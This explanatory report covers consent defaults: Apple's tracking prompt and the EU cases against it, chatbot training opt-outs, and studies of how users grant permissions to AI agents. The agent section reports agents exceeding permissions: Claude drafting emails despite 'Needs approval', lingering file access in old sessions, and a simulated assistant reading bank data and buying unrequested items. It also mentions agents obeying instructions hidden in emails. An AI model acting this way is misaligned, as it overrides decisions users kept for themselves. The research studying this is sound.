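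The estimates imply that, relative to Google's store, about 16% fewer new apps appeared on Apple's and about 7% more apps left it. The chance that a developer updated an app in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of around 7%. Apps used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment tools. The average of new user ratings rose by 0.03 stars, so users apparently did not think apps had become worse.

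Cheyre and colleagues call the harm small and mostly short-lived. They treat effects below 0.3 standard deviations as trivial, and nearly all of theirs are. The exception is the fall in new apps, at 0.38. They point out that this fall came right after the launch and that numbers recovered within weeks, which suggests developers paused rather than withdrew.

The comparison uses Google's store to estimate what would have happened in Apple's without ATT. But many developers sell in both stores, and one who loses money on iPhones may also cut back on Android. That would make the stores look more alike and hide part of the damage. The researchers also had no data on profits, so the comparison would miss a developer who lost a good deal of income but kept the app going.

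*The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, by Kesler, examines whether developers replaced advertising with charges to users. Kesler followed 583,834 apps on Apple's store and 901,182 on Google's monthly from February to December 2021, then checked the Apple apps once a year until 2025. App Tracking Transparency (ATT) raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points and the share with in-app purchases by 0.104 points. Kesler initially interpreted some small increases as a return of paid apps, but PPC Land reports that the July 2026 revision calls the increases economically negligible.

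The estimate for in-app purchases is less reliable because the two stores were already diverging before ATT. The loss of apps also weakens the four-year comparison. About 45% of the original Apple apps had disappeared by March 2025, partly because Apple began removing inactive ones in 2022. Kesler also examined reviews and found no increase in complaints about ads.

Developers did disclose more data collection. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%, and the share that disclosed collecting any data rose from 16.9% to 40.9%. Apps that entered the store after ATT were more likely to collect names and email addresses, which companies can use to recognise people without Apple's identifier.

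If developers did respond to ATT this way, refusing tracking protects people less than they think. But the figures come from privacy labels, which Apple had only just introduced when ATT began. A minority of apps had a label in 2021, and 85% did by 2025. If 35% had one in 2021, the added labels alone would have multiplied disclosed collection by about 2.4 (85 ÷ 35), which matches the rise from 16.9% to 40.9%. The difference between older and newer apps is better evidence that developers responded to ATT, though newer apps may collect email addresses for other reasons, such as running user accounts.

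### Fewer complaints about fraud

Most people never learn where their data went, so the benefits of refusing tracking are hard to find. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel, Raval and Tang, 2023) examined one possible benefit, a reduction in financial fraud complaints. ATT applied only to Apple's devices, so its effects should be strongest where more people have iPhones. The study compared US zip codes with different shares of iPhone users and linked ATT to fewer complaints.

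Users themselves would consider this a real gain, since hardly anyone wants to be defrauded, and it does not depend on whether they understood the dialog. The conclusion is less certain because areas with many iPhones differ from others in income and age. Fraud was also changing in 2021 for reasons connected with the pandemic, and may have changed differently in richer areas. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because many victims never file one.

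### What European regulators objected to

Competition authorities in several EU countries have acted against Apple over ATT. They objected mainly to two of its features, rather than to the requirement that apps ask permission to track users.

In Europe, people often have to answer twice, because privacy law often requires apps to obtain their own consent for personalised advertising. Many apps therefore show a consent screen and then Apple's dialog, and refusing either one stops the tracking. Apple does not show both for its own advertising. On 30 March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it applied App Tracking Transparency (ATT) between April 2021 and July 2023, because the arrangement was needlessly complex and hurt smaller publishers most. On 22 December 2025, Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million over the same double request. According to the law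 firm Steptoe, the Italian authority relied on the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position.

The other objection, about the difference Baviskar and colleagues tested, comes from Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. In February 2025 it took the preliminary view that Apple's dialogs steer users towards letting Apple use their data and refusing everyone else. Apple would have a commercial reason to do this, because it often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of developers' advertising revenue.

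Apple replies that the two requests are different because it does not combine data across companies for its own ads. This has some merit, but it does not justify every difference between the dialogs. Nick Heer, a technology writer quoted by Tsai (2026) in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, found the order of the buttons especially damning. The button to refuse is on top when other companies ask and at the bottom when Apple does.

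In October 2025, Apple warned that it might have to withdraw ATT from Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe*, 2025). It instead settled in Germany, where the Bundeskartellamt announced on 17 August 2026 that it had made Apple's promised changes binding for seven years. In *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), ZAW, one of the advertising associations that had complained, presents this as a finding that Apple broke the law. According to PPC Land, however, the case ended without a fine or a formal finding of infringement, and Apple still rejects the authority's assessment.

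Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said Apple may protect its users beyond what the law requires, as long as it does not favour its own services. He added that achieving the highest possible consent rates was "expressly not our aim". Equal treatment does not in itself require a softer request, since Apple could also have achieved it by putting the same warning in front of its own ads. The advertising associations go further and dispute whether a company as powerful as Apple should be able to add its own privacy rules to those in the law.

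### The new European request

Apple has since extended the changes beyond Germany. The new request arrived with iOS 27.2 in late October 2026 (Tsai, 2026). Rijo reports that it is the only version available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and is optional for developers elsewhere in the EU.

Apple's new prompt fills the screen and requests permission to "link" the user's activity with data from other companies, where the old dialog used the word "track". The buttons are "Allow" and "Reject". Under the German settlement, developers can use up to 4,000 characters to explain what personalised advertising means for their business, and can add a button that leads to more detail. They can also combine Apple's request with the one that privacy law requires, so that a single answer covers both. Throughout the EU, an app may now ask again a year after the last answer, unless the user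 has turned requests off.

Some of these changes should help users. One request takes less time than two, and the new text describes what companies do with the data more precisely than "track", which many people take to mean location tracking. Heer thinks the changes are mostly very good. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests, and a 4,000-character sales pitch would make them so.

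Letting developers repeat the request each year weakens ATT. Developers whose users agreed have no reason to ask again, so the rule mainly gives another chance to those whose users refused. The experiments support different predictions about consent rates. DeGiulio and colleagues found that developers' own wording made little difference, while Baviskar and colleagues found that Apple's made a large one. Researchers can compare consent rates in Britain and the United States, where the old dialog remains in use, with those in the five countries where the new one is compulsory. To learn whether people make better decisions, they would also have to ask users what they thought they had agreed to.

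## Chatbots that train on conversations unless the user objects

Apple moved iPhone users from opt-out to opt-in, but Anthropic made the opposite change with its chatbot, Claude, in autumn 2025. It had previously trained its models on people's conversations only with their agreement, but now does so unless they object, as other large American chatbot companies already did.

Training adjusts a model to better predict a given body of text. A model trained on conversations can pick up facts and phrases from them and sometimes reproduces passages word for word, though it does not keep the conversations in a file it can look up. Companies have no practical way to remove the influence of one conversation afterwards. The initial setting is therefore important, because someone who switches training off after a year may already have contributed a year of chats.

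### Training is the usual default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all train on chats by default. They analysed 28 documents from these six American developers, using the policies of May 2025 and taking account of Anthropic's later policy change.

The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention AI training, and the researchers' table marks its default as "Not Specified". They relied on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company may use people's interactions to develop its services, including AI models. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Meta. They write the same about Google, but their table lists an opt-out for Google, and Google's current help page describes one.

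*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and screens of five chatbots in February 2026. Training was on by default in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. The Chinese service DeepSeek reserved the right to train on chats and mentioned an opt-out, but did not clearly say where to find it. The comparison did not look inside the companies, so it shows what they allow themselves to do with chats, but not how many conversations they use.

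Business customers generally get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education plans unless the customer agrees. King and colleagues object that consumers have to seek out a protection that businesses get automatically.

Google's Gemini uses both opt-out and opt-in defaults. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), where EU or UK law applies, Google trains on typed chats unless the user opts out, on the basis of "legitimate interests". This legal ground lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effects on people. For sound and video recordings from Gemini's voice mode, Google relies on consent, and training is off until the user agrees. But transcripts of those spoken conversations follow the same opt-out rule as typed chats.

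### What people give up by opting out

To opt out of training, ChatGPT users once had to either change a setting that also switched off their chat history or file a request on a separate website. OpenAI later let them turn off training in the settings and keep their history, as the technology site Beebom reported in *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*.

The table shows how the setting works at three companies, based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as of early November 2026, and Google's notice and Anthropic's help pages as of August.

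| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that controls training | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Keep Activity" | "Help Improve our AI models" |
| Chat history after opting out | Stays | Google keeps new chats for only 72 hours | Stays |
| What a thumbs up or down can release for training | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats | The whole conversation |
| Temporary chats | No training, kept for up to 30 days | No training, kept for 72 hours | No training |

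Users lose the most by opting out in Gemini, where they give up both their chat history and the connection to Google services such as Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Photos. Someone who wants Gemini to find an old email must therefore let Google train on her chats. If she leaves the setting on, we learn very little about what she thinks of training.

In all three products, giving feedback can override an opt-out. Suppose a ChatGPT user who has opted out describes a worrying rash, then asks for a recipe in the same conversation and gives the recipe a thumbs up. OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including her description of the rash. She probably meant to rate the recipe, and if OpenAI had asked for permission at that moment, she could have decided whether to allow training on the rest.

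Christakis identified this override at OpenAI and xAI, but the current help pages describe similar exceptions at Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* opens with a list of cases in which the company uses people's chats that omits feedback. Further down, the page says that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

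Opt-outs have other exceptions, mostly for safety. Anthropic may train its harmful-content detection models on conversations that its safety systems have flagged. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, an access programme for approved users doing sensitive security work. Google's human reviewers may still read chats to protect users and the public.

Temporary chats let people decide for each conversation, which comes closer to just-in-time consent than a setting does. But users have to choose the mode before they start, and a chat about holiday plans can turn into one about a divorce. They also lose the conversation unless they save it and accept the ordinary rules for saved chats.

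The wording of the setting may matter too. King and colleagues argue that "Improve the model for everyone" makes people feel guilty about refusing. A user's chats may help other users, but they make almost no difference to the model she uses herself, and she gets the improvements from everyone else's chats whether she contributes or not. Allowing training is therefore partly a gift to other users, and the label mentions the benefit but not what she gives up. King and colleagues analysed documents, so they could not measure whether the label changes anyone's choice.

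### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic announced the change on 28 August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when used with those accounts, but not to business, government or education plans. Existing users saw a pop-up, and new users saw the choice when they signed up.

Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. The original deadline was apparently 28 September, the date given in Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note from mid-September.

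Anthropic's announcement describes the change as "giving users the choice" but does not mention the switch's default setting. Christakis reports that training was on by default and that people who accepted the new terms without turning it off had agreed to the training. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports the same default at sign-up. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classified the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

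The pop-up required users to choose but preset an answer, combining two designs that researchers usually test separately. Existing users could not remain on the default simply because they hadn't found the settings page, and Christakis considers the pop-up one of the more visible opt-outs. But they could still get past the window without thinking about training. Their choices would have been better evidence of what they wanted if neither answer had been preset.

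The same switch determined how long Anthropic keeps the data. The period stayed at 30 days for people who refused training and rose to five years for those who allowed it. These periods apply to Anthropic's internal systems, so people who refuse can still see their old chats. Anthropic says the longer period helps it develop models and improve safety. Someone willing to help train Claude cannot do so without letting the company store her chats for five years. Christakis recommends separating the two decisions.

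A user can still delete individual conversations to keep them out of future training. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. If the user adds even one question to an old chat, Anthropic may use the entire conversation for training.

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company stops training on a user's new chats when she turns training off, and it leaves her stored chats out of future training runs. Her data stay in models it has already trained and in training that has already begun.

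### Memory is a separate choice

Chatbots can also use past conversations as a memory, for instance to suggest vegetarian dinners to someone who has said she is vegetarian. Memory helps that person, whereas training passes what she wrote into a model that many people use. Under contextual integrity, these are different flows of information, so she can consistently want one and refuse the other.

OpenAI has separate settings for training and memory, and turning off training does not change the memory setting. King and colleagues found in 2025 that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot remembered details about users by default. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis reports that personalised ads were on by default and that, if memory was also on, OpenAI based its choice of ads partly on past chats and stored memories.

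Google states in its notice that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, but Gemini's memory may use sensitive details from earlier chats to personalise its answers. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of training and memory, but in ChatGPT it can still draw on existing memories unless the user turns off personalisation at the start.

### What British and American users know

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers, one of whom works at Google, recruited participants through Prolific without mentioning privacy. All but one had used ChatGPT, and over 70% had a university degree.

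On average, participants had taken 1.4 of the eight protective steps on the researchers' list. About 31% had deleted chats, and 27% had removed sensitive details from what they typed. Only 28.9% (61 people) knew they could opt out of training, and 7.1% (15 people) had done so. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share who had opted out could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

The paper reports that three-quarters of the 61 people who knew of the opt-out had not used it, but it gives the figure as 41 of 61, which is only about two-thirds. The "41" is probably a typo for "46". Only 15 people in the whole sample had opted out, so at least 46 of the 61, or three-quarters, had not.

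The researchers also showed participants a mock-up of a privacy screen and asked what opting out would do. The correct answer, which 54% chose, was that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep using their data. Just over half also wrongly believed that deleting their chats would, sooner or later, remove what the model had learned from them.

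These mistakes may help keep people on the default. People have no reason to opt out if they think it does nothing, and they can see no need to hurry if they think opting out also covers their past conversations.

People who used several chatbots, or used them for work, were much more likely to have opted out. The size of these differences is very uncertain because the analysis included only 15 opt-outs.

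Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States for *From Awareness to Practice*, recruiting them through social media, friends and colleagues. Participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. They mostly did not feel well informed about how chatbots handle data (2.3 out of 5) and had little confidence that chatbots handle it responsibly (2.0). Of the participants, 41% said they were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, 30% were neutral and 29% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to do so.

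The 41% is not comparable with the 7.1% in Britain, because it measures intentions and covers privacy settings of every kind. It may also be the share who were unlikely to look at their settings, not the share who were likely to. The paper's description of the method gives 5 as "very unlikely", but the reported average of 3.19 matches the percentages only if 5 means "very likely". The researchers probably reversed the scale before analysing it, which would make the 41% correct, but they may have mixed up the labels instead.

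### Did the default decide for them?

In the British survey, about 7% of users had opted out, 22% knew of the setting but had left it on, and 71% did not know they had a choice, so they kept the company's default.

They might have chosen the same setting themselves, though. In the survey, 73.9% said they were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies using chats to train and improve their models. Participants were less concerned about this than about any of the nine other situations in the survey. Most (75.8%) had already heard of the practice, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain their lack of concern. Only 9% were quite or very concerned, close to the 7.1% who had opted out, but the paper does not report whether these were the same people.

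Concern rose when the researchers described what training can lead to. About 30% were quite or very concerned that a model might keep information after the user had deleted the original, and about 42% that a skilled user could force a chatbot to reveal other people's personal data and chats. Malki and colleagues suspect that people understood "training" as improving an app generally. If so, the 73.9% shows that people accept the companies' usual description of training, but not that they accept its risks.

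Those risks may be small. Christakis found few publicly documented cases in which a major chatbot had revealed identifiable private chats. Christakis also describes a 2026 study in which researchers got Google's Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, but a novel is much easier to extract than a private chat because anyone can look up its opening lines and ask the model to continue. A well-informed person could therefore reasonably leave training on, particularly if she never types anything sensitive.

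Other evidence suggests that more people would object if asked. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, in which fewer than 29% accepted companies using health information from chats for training. Far more iPhone users also refused tracking once Apple required apps to ask, which suggests that a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of acceptance. However, people may mind being tracked across other companies' apps more than having their chats used for training.

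In the British survey, about a quarter of those who knew of the opt-out had used it (15 of 61). If everyone knew of it and behaved the same way, the opt-out rate would rise from 7% to about 25%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who care about privacy are more likely to have found the setting. But someone can know the setting exists without understanding what it does, and a good explanation might persuade more people to use it.

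Some people may also dislike training and know about the opt-out, but leave training on because they see no point in opting out. One participant in the British survey wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

Together, the surveys suggest that most people never consider the setting and most would leave it on if the company described training in its usual terms. They do not show what people would choose after a fuller explanation.

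### An experiment that could tell

A chatbot company could randomly assign new users to one of three sign-up screens: one with training preset to on, one with it preset to off, and one with no preset answer. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the default affects users' choices. That comparison alone would not show what users want, because people who don't mind either way also keep the preset.

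The third screen would help separate these cases, especially if it came with a short explanation of what the company trains on, who may read the chats, how long the company keeps them and what opting out cannot undo. The company could then offer people a dollar of credit to change their answer. People with no real preference should accept, while those who care should mostly decline. The table shows invented results for three possible populations.

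| If most people... | Allow training when it is preset to on | Allow it after an explanation, with no preset | Change their answer for a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| want to contribute | 93% | 85% | Few |
| do not mind either way | 93% | 50% | Most |
| would object if they understood | 93% | 30% | Few |

All three populations look the same in the first column, which is the kind of figure the British survey provides. Someone outside the company should write the explanation, because a company that wants the data could write one that persuades rather than informs. Researchers should also check what people understood and ask them a month later, with no preset answer, whether they still want the same setting.

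OpenAI and Google could already answer part of the question by counting how many accounts have turned training off. Anthropic's figures from autumn 2025 would be more informative, because existing users had to get past the pop-up to keep using Claude. If many of them turned training off, the preset was wrong for a large share of users. A low opt-out rate would be harder to interpret, because anyone who accepted the new terms without looking at the switch would count as having agreed.

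## Studies of how people grant permissions to AI agents

A chatbot's training setting is a single choice that covers every conversation, but an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, needs many smaller permissions. To book a flight, for example, an agent may need to check the user's calendar, find an old confirmation in her email, open a scan of her passport and pay with her card.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why the permission methods used on phones suit AI agents poorly. An installation screen cannot list the data an agent will need, because the agent works that out during the task. A run-time dialog can appear when the agent needs the data, but one task may involve so many pieces of data that users spend their time answering prompts for a job they wanted to delegate.

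Agents are also less predictable than apps. An agent can mistake text in an email or web page for an instruction, so even during a task the user approved, it may take a step the user did not foresee.

The timing of confirmation requests still matters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than once at the end.

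### Three ways to decide what an agent may do

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most of these systems use one of three designs or a mixture of them.

The agent can ask each time, so the traveller approves calendar access, the email search, use of the passport and the payment separately. A second AI model can review the actions instead, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Or the traveller can set standing rules for whole classes of action, such as "never open my passport scan".

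The commercial agents mostly required users' approval each time. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without approval, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.

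Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and a technical log marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. A draft does little harm, but users who chose this setting had no reason to expect exceptions. They could prevent them only by cutting off access to the tool.

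Withdrawing a permission could also be difficult. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, an old session kept its permission to read or delete files in a folder, and reopening the session restored that access. The researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Only six of the 21 academic proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

These observations come from outside the companies and predate Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default in most of its Claude apps.

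Researchers have put more effort into sparing users from permission prompts. Of the 21 proposals, six let people write permissions in ordinary language, five predict suitable permissions from the task without asking the user to specify any, and one, by Wu and colleagues, predicts them from the user's past decisions. Michael and Roesner compared how the systems work but did not compare how well people make decisions with them.

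### A simulated day with an agent

Yan compared the three designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

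One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model had already sorted the actions by whether they fitted the request, and the assistant carried out those that did and asked about the rest. The remaining 35 set four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They could set each rule to "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

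| | Asked each time | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with asking each time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from model review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple tests. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved compared with asking each time was not statistically significant.

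The model-review group provides little evidence of how reliable such models are, because the model made one decision per action before the study began and everyone in the group got the same decisions. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, so none went ahead in that group unless a person approved it. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions: booking the ride, moving a promotional email to the bin and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

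### Why the standing rules stopped so little

People mostly used their rules to postpone the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask me first" for all four of their rules.

The group faced 245 overreaching actions (7 × 35). Rules blocked 31 and let 15 through. The other 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them (67%). People approved 40% of the same actions when the assistant asked each time, and 46% under model review.

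Those approvals account for the whole difference. If people with standing rules had approved only 40.3% of their prompts, the number of overreaching actions that went ahead would have been

199 × 0.403 + 15 ≈ 95 out of 245.

The design would then have blocked 61%, slightly more than asking each time.

The 67% exaggerates how permissive this group was, because people who had chosen "never" did not get the prompts they would probably have refused. But this explains only part of the difference. When every action is counted, including those blocked by a rule, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead with standing rules, compared with 40% when the assistant asked each time.

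Yan's data cannot show why people approved more after setting rules. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they saw fewer prompts than the group that decided on everything. Choosing "ask me first" may have made them feel the safeguard had already worked. People in the model-review group knew the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they may have taken each prompt as a warning.

Two of the seven overreaching actions involved private data. The last column includes everyone who set rules. Ten of them had a "never" rule that blocked both of these actions, and two had a rule that allowed both automatically.

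| | Approved when asked each time | Approved under model review | Approved when a rule led to a prompt | Went ahead among all with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |

For the whole group, the gap between standing rules and asking each time was 13 points for bank transactions and 19 for messages. With so few participants, either gap could be due to chance. A "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any necessary action, but participants could not have known that when they set their rules. Someone who might later want help with her bills has good reason to choose "ask me first".

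### Were the approvals mistakes?

An action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. Even among people who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Approval rates for the other six actions were 32% when the assistant asked each time, 40% under model review and 61% when a rule led to a prompt. The pattern is the same with the call excluded, but some people may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

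Before the simulation, participants had answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the prompts for overreach concerned something the person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have found the request more reasonable in context. At the end, Yan asked participants which completed actions they had not wanted. The paper does not report their answers, which would be better evidence of mistakes than the number of approvals.

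Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs. This feeling is reasonable for someone who chooses "ask me first", since she keeps the final decision, but it is not evidence that she is better protected.

The simulation took about 11 minutes and did not risk participants' own money or messages. Yan also later recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules condition, for that condition only. Among the 94 people in the original random assignment, the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result.

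But the original groups contained 34, 44 and 16 people. If people were equally likely to be assigned each design, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. More people may have given up on the version that made them set rules first, and those who finished it may have been unusual. Yan was the study's only author and had no institutional funding, but registered the analysis in advance and released the data and code.

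Another difficulty with standing rules is that a real product would have to decide which rule covers each tool. Yan assigned the categories in advance for the experiment and separately tested a model that sorted tools by their descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model missed 14% of the tools that should have been stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### Approvals with narrower limits

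Yan's categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the ride the user had requested and the lounge pass she had not, so neither "never" nor "do it automatically" would have suited both purchases. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower permissions, which the user sets while looking at an actual request.

The permission system ConLeash works with tools that connect to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Suppose an agent wants to search a folder of sales documents for a price. An ordinary dialog offers to allow the search tool once or always, and "always" also covers a later search of the user's entire home folder. ConLeash can offer to allow searches only in the sales folder. The agent can then search that folder again without a prompt, but searching anywhere else triggers a new one. An AI model classifies what each action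 would do, and fixed rules then check whether the user has allowed it.

Sixteen people completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary dialog. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. ConLeash let 41.9% of actions go ahead without a prompt because they fell within earlier limits. Participants also said they better understood what they were authorising with ConLeash, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

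Participants in Li and colleagues' study were more willing to give a lasting answer when they could limit it, so limits may reduce the tendency to choose "ask me first" seen in Yan's study. However, the study does not report how often participants refused when prompted about an action that crossed a limit. If participants approved those prompts as readily as Yan's did, the limits would add little protection.

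The participants were also probably more careful than usual. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, yet they rarely chose it in the ordinary dialog. This may be because they were on a video call with one of the researchers who had built ConLeash, which may also have made them more favourable to it.

In another part of the study, participants wrote their own absolute limits, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of these 48 limits. The three failures involved vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos". People can evidently write a firm rule when they have a particular harm in mind, though the researchers had given these participants tasks with something to protect.

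### How well a model can predict the answer

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers, as researchers had tried with phone permissions. Wu and colleagues collected data for such predictions from 203 Americans, who imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might use, participants could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it.

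Preferences depended on both the context and the person. On average, people chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment data and 22.2% of financial data. In travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. Most people gave the same answer for all entertainment data, but far fewer did so in finance, shopping or travel.

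People often shared data that the task didn't need. They did so about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the data was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly thought it was unnecessary. A model trained on such decisions will also learn to overshare.

The researchers' model combined each person's earlier answers and background with the choices of similar people. It was correct 85.1% of the time. It wrongly shared 15.2% of what people would refuse and wrongly withheld 14.8% of what they would share. In the test data, about 69% of the answers were "always" and 31% were "never". Over 100 such requests, that gives:

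| | Model shares | Model withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Person would share (69) | 59 | 10 |
| Person would refuse (31) | 5 | 26 |

For an agent that handled 100 requests a day, the model would make about 15 mistakes a day, and about 5 of those would share data the user wanted to keep private. Sharing everything would lead to 31 mistakes a day, all of that kind. The model would share more private data against the wishes of someone who refuses more often.

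Restricting the model to high-confidence decisions can avoid most of its mistakes. Its accuracy was then 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two wrong, and leave the user to answer 74 prompts.

Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Sharing everything would have been right slightly more often but would have revealed far more private data. With one to four earlier queries, the model's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

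These figures cover only "always" and "never" answers and leave out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. When the assistant requested data it needed, people chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so more than half of those cases were left out. The test therefore shows how well a model can predict decisions that people are willing to settle in advance, which are probably the easier ones.

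Models do much worse when given only a general profile of the user. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models information about 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The information included people's attitudes to privacy and experience with AI, but none of the answers the models had to predict. The best model was right 40.4% of the time.

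That figure is not directly comparable with 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers. But information about people's attitudes and experience helped very little, raising the models' average accuracy from about 35% with no personal information to 38.6%. Larger models were only slightly more accurate than smaller ones. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, and they may be the most likely to use agents.

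### Does a correct prediction count as consent?

Suppose an agent sends a traveller's passport number to an airline without asking her, and she would have agreed. The result matches her preference and saves her a few seconds, but she has not consented, because correctly predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their permission.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes consent in ordinary settings as a way for people to set boundaries around their person, property or information. A model can predict where someone would set a boundary, but that person has not set it and may not know a decision was made.

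*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that people can authorise a procedure instead of each decision. For example, a user might let an agent predict her choices about entertainment data, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong and that she can check and reverse what it does. Her consent then covers the wrong predictions as well as the right ones, because she accepted that risk. The agent's accuracy affects whether she made a good bargain, but not whether she consented.

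According to *The Axiom of Consent*, agreement in one area cannot be assumed to carry over to another, and a delegation still in force does not prove that the person still agrees. For example, permission to predict a user's taste in films does not cover their tax documents. Users also need a practical way to withdraw permission, which the old sessions in Claude Cowork lacked.

It also matters who turned the prediction on. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on its users' behalf. The term can mislead, because users may not have delegated anything. When Claude created a draft under "Needs approval", the user had explicitly kept the decision for herself, as had anyone in Wu and colleagues' study who asked to be consulted next time. Even a perfect prediction would not give these users what they asked for,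 which was to make the decision themselves.

A model may also predict what someone would click rather than what she wants. A model that perfectly predicted the answers of Yan's standing-rules group would have approved 133 overreaching actions, including 24 that people had earlier said the assistant should never take. Preferences can change with experience. In Wu and colleagues' study, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once when the assistant requested only necessary data, compared with 79% when it also requested unnecessary data.

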